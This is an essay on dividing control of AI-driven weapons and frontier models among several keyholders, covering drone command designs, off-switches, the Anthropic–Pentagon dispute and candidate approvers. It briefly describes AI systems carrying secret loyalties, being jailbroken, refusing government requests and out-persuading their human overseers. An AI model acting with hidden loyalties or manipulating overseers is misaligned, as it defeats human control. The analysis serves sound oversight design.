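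## How would it apply to military use of AI?

A general who wants to seize parliament needs hundreds of soldiers to obey him, but he may need only a computer if he has armed drones controlled by AI. Multi-party authorization could require him to get other people's approval before using them. It would probably work best if keyholders approved whole missions instead of single shots, and if armed missions at home needed many more approvals than missions abroad. No military is publicly known to have built such a system.

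### Orders that nobody can refuse

Colonels, captains and sergeants pass a general's orders down to the soldiers, and any of them can refuse. With autonomous weapons, a general could send an order directly to the machines. Mechanics would still service the machines, but they might not learn of the order until the machines had carried it out.

Forethought notes that today's military AI systems follow instructions and leave human operators responsible for obeying the law. If those operators were removed, the systems would have to refuse illegal orders themselves. Forethought wants developers to train them to do so, but expects some people to distrust an AI's judgement when the law is unclear. Someone trying to misuse the systems could also use AI-written legal arguments to persuade them to help. Forethought therefore also proposes dividing command among several people.

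### Two ways to divide command

One possibility, split command, keeps the normal military hierarchy. Each junior officer controls a small group of weapons, and a general can use many weapons only by giving orders to those officers.

Under joint approval, a large group of weapons acts as one force, but orders to it take effect only after several people approve them. Larger changes to its objective need more approvals. Moving a patrol to the next valley might need two, while attacking a new country might need seven. Forethought adds that a court could have the chance to veto unlawful orders. The court would have to learn of an order in time to stop it.

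### Ten thousand drones

Suppose an army has 10,000 armed drones, and a general could seize the capital with 1,000 of them if other forces stayed out of the way. Under split command, 100 officers control 100 drones each, so the general would need at least ten of them to cooperate. Under joint approval, seven of nine keyholders must agree before the drones can be used against the capital, and the general is not a keyholder.

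| Who controls the force | Whom the general must win over | Refusals that stop him | Who could still resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| The general alone | Nobody | None can | No other drones |
| Split command | 10 of 100 officers | 91 | Officers with 9,000 drones |
| Joint approval | 7 of 9 keyholders | 3 | No other drones |
| Both together | 7 keyholders and 10 officers | 3 keyholders or 91 officers | Officers with 9,000 drones, if keyholders approve |

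Joint approval requires fewer accomplices than split command, but they are harder to find. Under split command, the general can choose the ten most loyal of 100 officers. If each officer independently had a one-in-ten chance of joining him, at least ten would be willing 55% of the time. If each of the nine keyholders under joint approval had the same chance, at least seven would be willing about once in 330,000 times.

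He would still have to find the willing officers without asking an honest one who might report him. Split command also leaves most of the drones with officers outside the plot, whereas seven corrupt keyholders would control the entire force.

The odds also assume that people decide independently, but nine senior officials could easily owe their jobs to the same president. Relying on junior officers has a similar weakness, because a general who can transfer drones from an officer who refuses to one who obeys doesn't have to persuade anybody. Large transfers should therefore need approval too.

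Using both designs would be safest. Each drone would need an order from its own officer within a mission the keyholders had approved, so the general would need 17 accomplices. That is far fewer than the 1,000 soldiers he might have needed before, but much better than none.

Splitting command of drones among several officers becomes a weaker safeguard as each officer controls more of them. If better AI lets one officer run 1,000 drones, a general who wants to misuse them needs only one accomplice. Armies will be tempted to give officers that much control because it saves staff.

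The Pentagon is already planning a headquarters under a four-star officer that would combine the military's scattered drone programmes and start operating by October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* reports that the command's job is to build and provide robotic systems for the rest of the military, whose own officers might still control them in battle. Centralizing the programmes therefore doesn't mean that one officer could order every drone to attack.

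The president can set up the command under existing law, but the Senate has to confirm its commander, as National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains. The commander's orders would not need Senate approval.

### Several suppliers and an off-switch

Dividing command does not help if the drones secretly obey someone else. Forethought proposes buying autonomous weapons from several suppliers, so that no supplier could stage a coup by subverting its own products. Those suppliers would also have to use AI from different developers. Otherwise, one developer's model could design or pilot every drone and give them all the same secret loyalty or security flaw.

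Suppose four suppliers each provide 2,500 of the 10,000 drones. A disloyal supplier could still seize the capital, with drones to spare, unless the other 7,500 responded quickly. Requiring seven signatures for that response would help the plotters by delaying it. Keyholders should therefore approve a plan for defending the government in advance, with strict limits on where the drones could go.

Forethought also recommends a hard-coded remote off-switch that would work even if the AI did not behave as its designers intended. For example, a simple circuit could cut power to the weapon when it received the right signal, but plotters could try to jam that signal. The army could instead make drones disarm unless they regularly received a new approval, but then an enemy could disarm them by jamming those approvals.

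The off-switch also needs several holders. A president who held it alone could shut down any unit that resisted him. If any one of nine people could use it, a single foreign agent among them could disable the army during an invasion. Requiring two or three holders to agree to a shutdown, and giving each region a separate switch, would reduce both dangers.

### Shots or missions

Requiring several people to approve every shot would be unworkable in a large battle. If each of the 10,000 drones found a target every ten minutes, the keyholders would get 1,000 requests a minute. With three people each spending 30 seconds on every request, the army would need 1,500 approvers working without a break. They would see a blurry picture and a computer's recommendation, and most would soon approve whatever the computer recommended. Drones that had lost radio contact could not send a request.

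Keyholders could instead approve a mission with fixed limits on place, time, targets and numbers. A commander might request permission to use up to 200 drones against tanks and artillery for the next 12 hours, in an area of 20 by 30 kilometres east of a river, with no firing within 500 metres of a hospital. The keyholders could study a map, question the commander and decide in perhaps 20 minutes. Within those limits, one officer could direct the drones, or the drones could choose their own targets.

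A technical lock could enforce some of the limits, much like the proposed licences for AI chips. A separate safety circuit in each drone would check the keyholders' signature, the time and the drone's position before arming the weapon. The signed order would list the drones' serial numbers, so the commander couldn't send 2,000 instead of 200. An enemy can fake satellite navigation signals, so the circuit would need another way to check the drone's position.

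Mission approval is better at preventing coups than at preventing mistakes. Keyholders would be suspicious of a plan to send armed drones to parliament. But when they approve an attack on tanks, they can't tell whether a drone will misidentify a school bus as a tank, so the army would still need good testing and people who watch the drones and can stop them.

The limits also have to be narrow. Permission to attack any hostile force in the country for 90 days would leave the keyholders with nothing to decide until it expired. The law could prevent this by setting a maximum area and duration for each kind of mission.

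### Does slower command lose wars?

Military leaders have good reasons to dislike extra approvals. A crew that waits 20 minutes for signatures may lose the target or be killed. An enemy could also kill the keyholders or jam their communications. US defence secretary Pete Hegseth said "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it" when he announced the Autonomous Warfare Command in September 2026. The Straits Times cites estimates that drones cause about 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine.

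ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes an order from Hegseth on equipment for defending against drones. Commanders must weigh the risk of waiting as well as the risk of using the equipment, and anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation. The order covers how quickly troops get the equipment and does not change the rules for using it, but it shows how much pressure a keyholder would face for saying no in wartime.

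The objection that multi-party approval is too slow is strongest for approvals during a battle. Keyholders can approve most missions beforehand and urgent defences months ahead. For example, a ship's crew could have standing permission to shoot down missiles that come within 20 kilometres.

The argument is much weaker for the use of force at home. A coup needs armed force in the country's own capital, where a government hardly ever has an honest reason to send thousands of armed drones within five minutes. The thresholds can therefore differ:

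| Order | Possible use threshold | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| Shoot down an incoming missile | One officer, under a standing approval | Seconds |
| Attack within an approved mission abroad | One officer | Seconds or minutes |
| Start a new mission in a war under way | Two of three commanders | Minutes |
| Attack a new country | Five of nine keyholders | Usually hours or days |
| Use armed drones at home | Seven of nine keyholders, with a possible court veto | Usually hours |

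Forethought tentatively suggests an even stricter rule, under which fully autonomous weapons could never fire on the country's own citizens. At home, the weapons could fight only foreign invaders or hostile AI systems. Human soldiers, who could refuse orders, would have to deal with any uprising by people.

A ruler could try to get around that rule by calling protesters foreign agents. A limit based on place would be harder to evade, because a drone can check its position more easily than a person's loyalty. It would also disarm drones that a general had sent abroad on an approved mission and then recalled to attack the capital.

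But Ukraine has had to fight most of its war on its own territory, where requiring seven signatures for every mission could have been disastrous. A country under invasion would need a war zone in which the lower threshold for missions abroad applied. Parliament could approve the zone for 30 days at a time and exclude the capital from it, except for air defence. The design is most likely to fail if enemy troops reach the capital and the keyholders have to act quickly.

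### The rules in force

The main US rule is Directive 3000.09, a Defense Department policy on weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action. The department issued it in 2012 and updated it in 2023. Unless a weapon is exempt, three senior officials must review and approve it before development and again before deployment: the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the under secretary for policy and another under secretary.

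The directive requires multi-party authorization only for new kinds of weapon, so a second person does not have to approve each use. The three reviewers are not independent, because the president chooses them all and the two under secretaries work for the defence secretary. The deputy secretary can waive the review when the military has an urgent need.

Other parts of the directive would help keyholders do their job. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the directive requires that operators and commanders understand what a weapon can and cannot do, and that its controls be "readily understandable to trained operators". Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth in June 2026 that the directive's procedures also keep the weapons within a geographic area and allow people to stop them. A bounded mission needs these limits, among others, but a commander can set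 them without anyone else's approval.

Gallego (2026) feared that a rushed update to the directive might shorten testing or reduce human judgement over the use of force. President Trump had just ordered the update in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, which gave the department 90 days to revise the directive so that AI systems "respect the chain of command". The update was due by 3 September, but it is unclear whether the department has issued it.

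Congress may put some limits into law. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill with rules that emphasize human judgement and responsibility (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The bill also urges the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI. A law would at least be harder to change than a directive, which the department can rewrite by itself.

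In November 2024, President Joe Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed in Peru that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their agreement was a political statement and did not provide for inspections. A US defence law passed the following month made it national policy that AI should not weaken the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

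Both commitments guard against a machine starting a nuclear war, but neither requires more than one person to decide, so both are compatible with the American president's sole authority over nuclear weapons.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

In 2026 Anthropic tried to limit the US military's use of its Claude models by contract. It let the military use them for weapons development, foreign intelligence and offensive hacking, but its contract terms prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026).

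In January, Hegseth told the Defense Department (also called the Department of War since 2025) to require "any lawful use" in its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the later court opinion, reports that he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, and he formally did so on 3 March.

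The department then ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. It also barred its contractors from using them in work for the department. These measures, which may have been a punishment, went well beyond ending a contract.

The department said it could not rely on Claude in an operation. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) reports that the department had evidence that Claude had refused some government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material describing violence. Anthropic had also raised concerns about Claude's use in a sensitive overseas operation, which press reports identified as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Officials feared that people might die if the model refused during a mission.

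Anthropic sued, and two courts applying different laws have reached different results. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled one designation unlawful. The law she applied concerns adversaries who might sabotage a system, and she found that the government had no good reason to expect sabotage. According to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, she wrote that the government wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic".

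On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law in that case, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product and disrupt its operation. The majority reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. They accepted that the company had "noble intentions" but held that its motives did not matter. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) notes that the dissenting judge thought this law required malicious intent too.

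Anthropic petitioned the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reported. A week later, 17 former national security officials supported the company, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They noted that Hegseth had announced his decision four days before making the formal determination, and argued that he had supplied the reasons afterwards.

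On 18 November, the government opposed a request for a rehearing, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The request was still pending two days later. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to grant it because that court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

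### Can a supplier hold a veto?

Forethought had counted on contracts as a safeguard, partly because a government cannot change a supplier's terms by itself. Hegseth indeed never made Anthropic accept his wording, but he didn't need to, because he could exclude the company and buy from its competitors.

Anthropic could therefore veto the use of its own product, but not the military's use of AI in general. Similarly, a NATO host country can ground its own planes but can't stop the United States from using other bombers. A supplier's veto would be stronger if nobody else had a comparable model. The former officials noted that the Pentagon was still interested in Anthropic's Mythos model because of its hacking abilities.

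Having several suppliers makes a secret loyalty less dangerous but weakens each supplier's veto. Suppose four companies offer equally good models, and each independently has a 70% chance of refusing to help with mass surveillance. All four would refuse only 24% of the time, so the government would probably find one that agreed. A rule that every supplier must follow would avoid this problem.

The government's best argument is that voters choose the president and Congress, but not Amodei. In a democracy, elected leaders and the officers who answer to them decide how the military fights, within the law. A company that can forbid autonomous weapons could later refuse to help defend an ally. The White House memorandum makes this argument national policy by directing agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on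 or prevent its use.

Anthropic argued that current AI models are too unreliable to choose and attack targets without a person, and that large-scale surveillance would threaten Americans' privacy. It did not claim a right to command the military, and it told its customer in advance about its limits on these uses. No company has to sell its product for every purpose. Limiting the military to "lawful" uses is a weak protection against a ruler, because his lawyers interpret the law first and the courts may take months to correct them.

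The government is right that one company's chief executive should not decide how a democracy defends itself. But that is a reason to give the veto to someone with a better claim to it, such as a court or a body Congress has set up. It doesn't justify leaving the president unchecked, or explain why the department had to blacklist Anthropic when it could have just stopped buying Claude.

The appeals court's reasoning could also affect technical locks. If training a model to refuse a task counts as manipulation, a supplier that built in a requirement for a second approval might also count as a supply-chain risk. The former officials warned that no company could keep its safety commitments if any safeguard the department disliked could lead to such a designation. Companies are therefore unlikely to install these locks on military AI unless Congress requires them or the department asks for them.

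## Who would hold the keys?

No independent person or body in the United States has to approve a frontier AI model (one of the most capable of its time) before its developer trains it or uses it internally. Several bodies can intervene later. In June 2026 the US government intervened, leading Anthropic to switch off two models for every customer. But the officials who hold that power answer to the president, so it would do little to stop a president who wanted the models for himself.

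No one person could easily appoint or dismiss a good keyholder, and a ruler could not choose her successor. She would know enough to judge a request, withstand pressure and be reachable when needed. Every obvious candidate fails to meet at least one of these requirements.

### Who can stop a developer now

OpenAI's nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove the company's directors. In October 2025 OpenAI reached agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that let the Foundation's safety and security committee halt a model's release, even when the company's own rules would allow it. A release doesn't need the committee's approval and goes ahead unless the committee halts it.

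OpenAI's directors have learned how hard it is to use their power against a popular chief executive. They dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, but more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. Most of the directors who had removed him then left the board.

Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no shares in the company. The trustees can choose a majority of Anthropic's directors, but they have no vote on individual models. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

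The European Commission has had stronger legal powers since August 2026. It can demand information about a model, test it, require the developer to restrict it or withdraw it from the EU market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. The EU's AI Act covers models that developers place on that market, so a company that used a model only internally could largely avoid the Act.

In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but the companies can ignore it. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article, says it amounts to no regulation. Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* says it is unclear which agency should check the companies, and that no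 threshold defines when a company has broken the commitment.

| Who | When they can act | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety committee | Before or after release, if it chooses to | Yes, inside the company |
| Anthropic's trust | Afterwards, by changing directors | Yes, but not over a particular model |
| US Commerce Department | Before or after release, by requiring an export licence | Yes |
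| US agencies under Executive Order 14409 | Before release, if the developer takes part | No |
| European Commission | Once the model is on the EU market | Yes, in the EU |
| Auditors and board committees in the White House accord | Whenever the company lets them | No |

Only the export licence makes a developer wait for an outsider's yes, and only for foreign access.

### The June order

Outside control looked even weaker before June 2026. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* claimed that no government could have stopped Anthropic from releasing Mythos Preview, a model that could reportedly find and exploit flaws in every major operating system.

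On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, called the order the first known use of US export controls of this kind.

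The department's letter did not explain the danger in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. According to Anthropic, the technique amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. The company said this had turned up a few minor, already known weaknesses that other companies' models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, but the government published nothing that would let outsiders check the company's account.

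Kahn (2026), Fortune's AI editor, reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that some observers saw the order as further punishment for Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, and that others thought Anthropic had brought it on itself by describing its product as a munition.

The government let some trusted American organizations use Mythos again on 26 June and withdrew the controls on 30 June. The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, saying that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases. MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models* reports that the company also promised to let the government evaluate models before release.

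OpenAI had meanwhile delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and limited access to a small group of vetted partners. Altman said he didn't mind extensive testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, note that informal negotiations ended both restrictions within weeks. They cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider this kind of "presidential regulation" less transparent, accountable and stable than ordinary law.

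The order showed that a government can stop the sale of a frontier model in one evening. But its terms still allowed Anthropic's American executives and staff to use the models, even though hundreds of millions of people lost access to Fable. A safeguard against concentrated power should do the opposite.

### Voluntary testing, with a threat behind it

Ten days before the June order, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, opens by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes it as the latest in a series of orders on AI and cybersecurity.

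McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explains that the order gave the Treasury and two security agencies 60 days to devise secret tests of models' hacking abilities and to decide which models were strong enough to count as "covered". Developers could then choose to give the government early access, for up to 30 days according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026). The order expressly disclaims any authority to require licences or advance clearance, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*.

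Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, thought it amounted to compulsory approval anyway. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, written during the June restrictions, he argued that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to pass, so every request would be refused. The refusals were short-lived, but the requirements stayed unclear. Leicht's *Locked Down* later reported that the administration had refused to publish its framework.

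According to the Cato Institute, Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House's task force on superintelligence, has since said the government would probably use export controls again on a company that did not "cooperate". A developer that hears this will treat the voluntary test as a condition of release. The president's officials therefore have something close to a veto over public releases, without fixed criteria or any duty to give reasons.

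Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants Congress to replace this with a law. In his essay of 30 November, summarized in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), he proposes requiring developers to assess risks before training a frontier model or using it internally. The government could block training, internal use or public release through a defined procedure. The law would close the gap left by the June order, but it would also give the government one more power over its critics, because a single administration could still do all the blocking.

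In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, Ball objects to licensing as too deep a concentration of power over so basic a technology, and prefers private organizations that verify safety claims. His objection is persuasive against a single licensing agency, but much weaker against a licence that needs the consent of several bodies.

### Nine candidates

| Candidate | Who can remove them | Knowledge | Main pressure | Quickly available? | Who picks the successor |
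|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executives | The board | Excellent | Investors and customers | Yes | The board |
| Employees | Executives | Excellent on detail | Their jobs and shares | Yes | Colleagues, if they vote |
| Auditors | Usually the company that pays | Good, with access | Losing the contract | Within days | Usually the company |
| Ministers | The head of government | Secret intelligence, little AI | Loyalty and career | Yes | The head of government |
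| Legislators | Voters and their parties | Poor without staff | Their parties | Usually | Voters and their parties |
| US federal judges | Congress, by impeachment | Law, little AI | Deference on security | Yes, if on duty | The president and Senate |
| Foreign governments | Their own voters or rulers | Depends on access | Trade and defence | Yes | Their own countries |
| Citizens chosen by lot | Nobody, for a fixed term | Only what others teach them | Bribes and threats | Only if on call | Another draw |
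| AI systems | Whoever trains them | Can read everything | Jailbreaks and retraining | Always | Whoever trains the next one |

Executives and employees know the most about a model, but they are badly placed to veto it. Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the next decade, about 80% of which it can't cancel, according to Common Dreams. If an executive vetoed a model, the company would still owe more than $400 billion for computing. Government customers can also change their minds about which limits they will accept. In Mounk's *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI*, Ball recounts that the Pentagon accepted Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons in 2024, and again when it expanded the contract in 2025, before punishing the company for keeping them.

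Employees could elect keyholders from among themselves. This would stop a chief executive from choosing the keyholders, but she could still dismiss them unless the law protected their jobs. Many employees also own shares that gain value when a model goes on sale. A government could disqualify many employees overnight by barring foreign nationals, who Ball estimates make up as much as half of the research staff at frontier developers. Under the June order, all foreign nationals at Anthropic lost access to the two models.

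### Auditors who don't depend on the company

Auditors come from outside the company and can learn enough to judge a model. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want them to have secure access to information that developers don't publish. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes putting independent examiners inside AI companies, much as the Pentagon stations staff in its contractors' factories, so that they would see decisions while the company was still making them.

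Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that limits on developing and deploying frontier AI can be verified, reported and independently audited. But an auditor may have no power to stop a run, even if she finds every problem. To make her a keyholder, the law would also have to require her signature before the run could proceed.

Who pays an auditor matters at least as much as what the auditor can access. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories normally chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to a randomly chosen group of factories, paid them from a central fund and checked some of their work. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories then polluted less.

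AI companies could pay into a similar fund. That would partly answer a complaint by Hot Air, a partisan site, that the organizations likely to audit AI companies have financial and personal ties to Anthropic. Random assignment would not help if nearly everyone in a small field had worked with the same few companies. Auditors would therefore also have to declare their past employers and investments.

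### Ministers, legislators and judges

A minister can claim a democratic mandate and see secret intelligence, but the leader he is supposed to check can dismiss him. Jay Clayton, the new head of the White House's Super Intelligence Force, plans the response to threats from very advanced AI, according to Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind*. He could give a president excellent advice, but as a keyholder he would be a very weak check on that president, who could dismiss him.

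Expert officials are only slightly safer as keyholders. In 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models, hired a director who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic. Senior officials fired him within days, according to Hyperdimensional.

Legislators from several parties would be better keyholders, because a president can't dismiss opposition leaders. US law already identifies a suitable group. The president may restrict information about the most sensitive covert operations to eight members of Congress, four from each party, who include the party leaders and the heads of the intelligence committees. The president has to inform them but doesn't need their consent. If an act required five of the eight to agree, at least one member of each party would have to approve it.

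They would need their own technical staff, since eight busy politicians can't assess a training run by themselves. They would also need a law to give them the power. Wiblin notes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that the November 2026 elections gave Democrats at least 250 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. Overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Even if every Democrat agreed, supporters would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 40 in the House.

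Federal judges serve for life, so they have the least to fear from a president. Many courts have a duty rota, and judges are used to urgent requests. But they normally hear only the facts that lawyers bring them. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves spying inside the United States, usually hears from the government alone. Between 1979 and 2012 it rejected 11 of about 33,900 applications. Its judges also got the government to change or withdraw some requests, so the figure overstates how readily they gave approval. Even so, a court that decides on AI should have a permanent lawyer who argues for refusal.

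Courts could also limit other keyholders. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, argue that restricting the release of an open model, or access to one over the internet, would count as an administrative prior restraint, a ban on speech before it occurs, which American judges very rarely allow. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects algorithms but not weights. A law that controlled the use of weights would therefore be easier to defend in court than one that stopped researchers from publishing their methods.

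### Foreigners and citizens chosen by lot

Foreign governments are the only candidates completely outside a ruler's chain of appointment. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarizes an article by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr, who suggest that countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the EU's members should give AI companies access to their combined markets only if the companies accept testing before release and independent audits. More than 30 political leaders have backed a call for an international AI agency.

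Market access gives other countries good leverage over a company that wants foreign customers, but not over a military that wants a model for its own use and has no foreign sales to lose. The home government can also bar foreigners from using a model. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but the June order barred all foreign nationals from the model, which would have included the institute's British staff.

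In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (2026), Kevin Frazier proposes a council of 100 ordinary Americans whom the government would choose at random to represent the country. After three months of briefings, they would serve for two years and select three "constitutions", the documents that set out the values a model should follow. Only developers that wanted federal contracts would have to train their models on one of the three.

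Random selection makes it very hard for a ruler to fill a large body with his supporters. Suppose 40% of citizens would approve anything he asked for. A random group of nine citizens would include at least six supporters about 10% of the time. For a group of 100, the chance of including at least 67 supporters is less than one in ten million.

The briefing is the weak point of Frazier's plan. Experts from government and industry would write the training materials, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would help choose them. A president who controlled the center could influence what all 100 citizens learned, so their votes would no longer be independent. The council is also too slow for urgent requests. It would be best at setting general rules, such as which uses of a model always need several approvals.

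### AI systems as keyholders

Developers could train an AI system to refuse certain tasks until several people approve. The system could read the whole request, including every line of code, at any hour. Its owner could not sway it with offers of shares or threats to family, as they could a human reviewer.

However, whoever controls the training could easily remove the refusal. Nine copies of one model would also effectively be a single keyholder, because an argument that fooled the first copy would probably fool the rest. Models from different developers would be safer, though they might share weaknesses if trained on similar data.

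During the June dispute, Anthropic wrote that no developer could currently make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, and that people would probably find a jailbreak that broadly defeated Fable's safeguards. A plotter might therefore also persuade an AI keyholder that the other approvals had already arrived. A small conventional program should check the signatures instead, since persuasion can't make it accept a false one.

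Succession is the hardest problem with AI keyholders. Developers replace their models every few months, and with each new version the company in effect appoints a new keyholder. An AI keyholder should therefore be able to object, delay a request or call in more people, but its approval shouldn't count toward the use threshold.

### Persuading the keyholders

A ruler may prefer to persuade keyholders with AI instead of replacing them. Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either another person or OpenAI's GPT-4. When the model had a few facts about its opponent, such as age and politics, it was the more persuasive side in 64% of the debates that had a winner. In a larger study that year, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

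A keyholder with expert staff and a week to think should do better than those participants, who were members of the public arguing about politics. But expertise offers only limited protection. Wrong advice presented as coming from an AI system misled even very experienced radiologists, and the Cato Institute writes that the first models advanced enough to outsmart the people stress-testing them appeared in 2026.

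The danger grows if the person making the request has a better model than the people judging it. He could have it study each keyholder's speeches and write a different argument for each of the nine. Keyholders should have access to another developer's model that is at least as good, and use it to look for flaws in the request. They should not talk to the model they are deciding about, for the same reason that Hastings-Woodhouse would keep the official who halts training away from the model being trained.

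### Mixing the panel

A panel should combine different types of keyholder, since each type has a different weakness. Suppose a law created nine keyholders: two legislators from each of the two main parties, two retired judges, two auditors from a centrally paid pool and one person from a citizens' council. If six of them had to approve each use, a president who could count on his own party's two legislators would still need four of the other seven. If each of those seven had an independent one-in-ten chance of giving in, he would succeed about once in 370 attempts.

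The law would also have to cover vacancies. If it required two-thirds of the serving members and a president left six seats empty, two people could approve any request. A fixed requirement of six would avoid that, but the three remaining members could not approve even an urgent and proper request. Each body could reduce the problem by naming in advance two deputies who would take over automatically.

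### Nine founding states

The philosopher William MacAskill describes how states could share the keys in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026). He proposes a joint project to build AGI, modelled on Intelsat, the international organization that set up the first worldwide satellite network. He calls the proposal "almost certainly off-base in the specifics", but it is detailed enough to test.

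The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The last four supply essential parts of the chip industry. Members would agree not to use more than 10²⁷ FLOP to train a model without the project's approval. China could join later.

To prevent any one country from controlling the resulting AI, MacAskill would encrypt the model's weights and give each founder a part of the key, perhaps using Shamir's secret sharing. At least two-thirds of the founders would have to agree to decrypt the weights. With nine founders, any six could decrypt them and any four could block decryption.

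Most of these governments depend on the United States for their defence, so they are less independent than if they were nine unconnected parties. The United States would need five of the other eight to help it decrypt the weights. If each independently had a 50% chance of giving in to American pressure, the United States would get at least five about 36% of the time. A threat to withdraw troops from all of them at once would raise that chance.

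Each founder would also have to decide who held its part of the key at home. Under the Quebec Agreement, Churchill gave Britain's consent almost by himself. A founder could avoid giving one person that much control by dividing its part again, for example between its government, its opposition and a court.

### Votes that don't match the keys

The project would have a separate voting system based on investment. The United States would have 52% of the equity and the other eight founders 15% between them. Countries that followed the project's rules would share 10%, and other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23%.

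A simple majority would settle ordinary questions, so the United States, with 52% of the votes, could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six founders. The United States could block any major decision, because everyone else's votes would fall short of two-thirds.

Under the main proposal, the United States could not pass a major decision alone. If every country outside the founding group voted no, the United States and all eight partners would have 67% of the vote, barely above the required two-thirds. If the eight held equal stakes, losing one would reduce the total to 65.1%, which is too little to pass.

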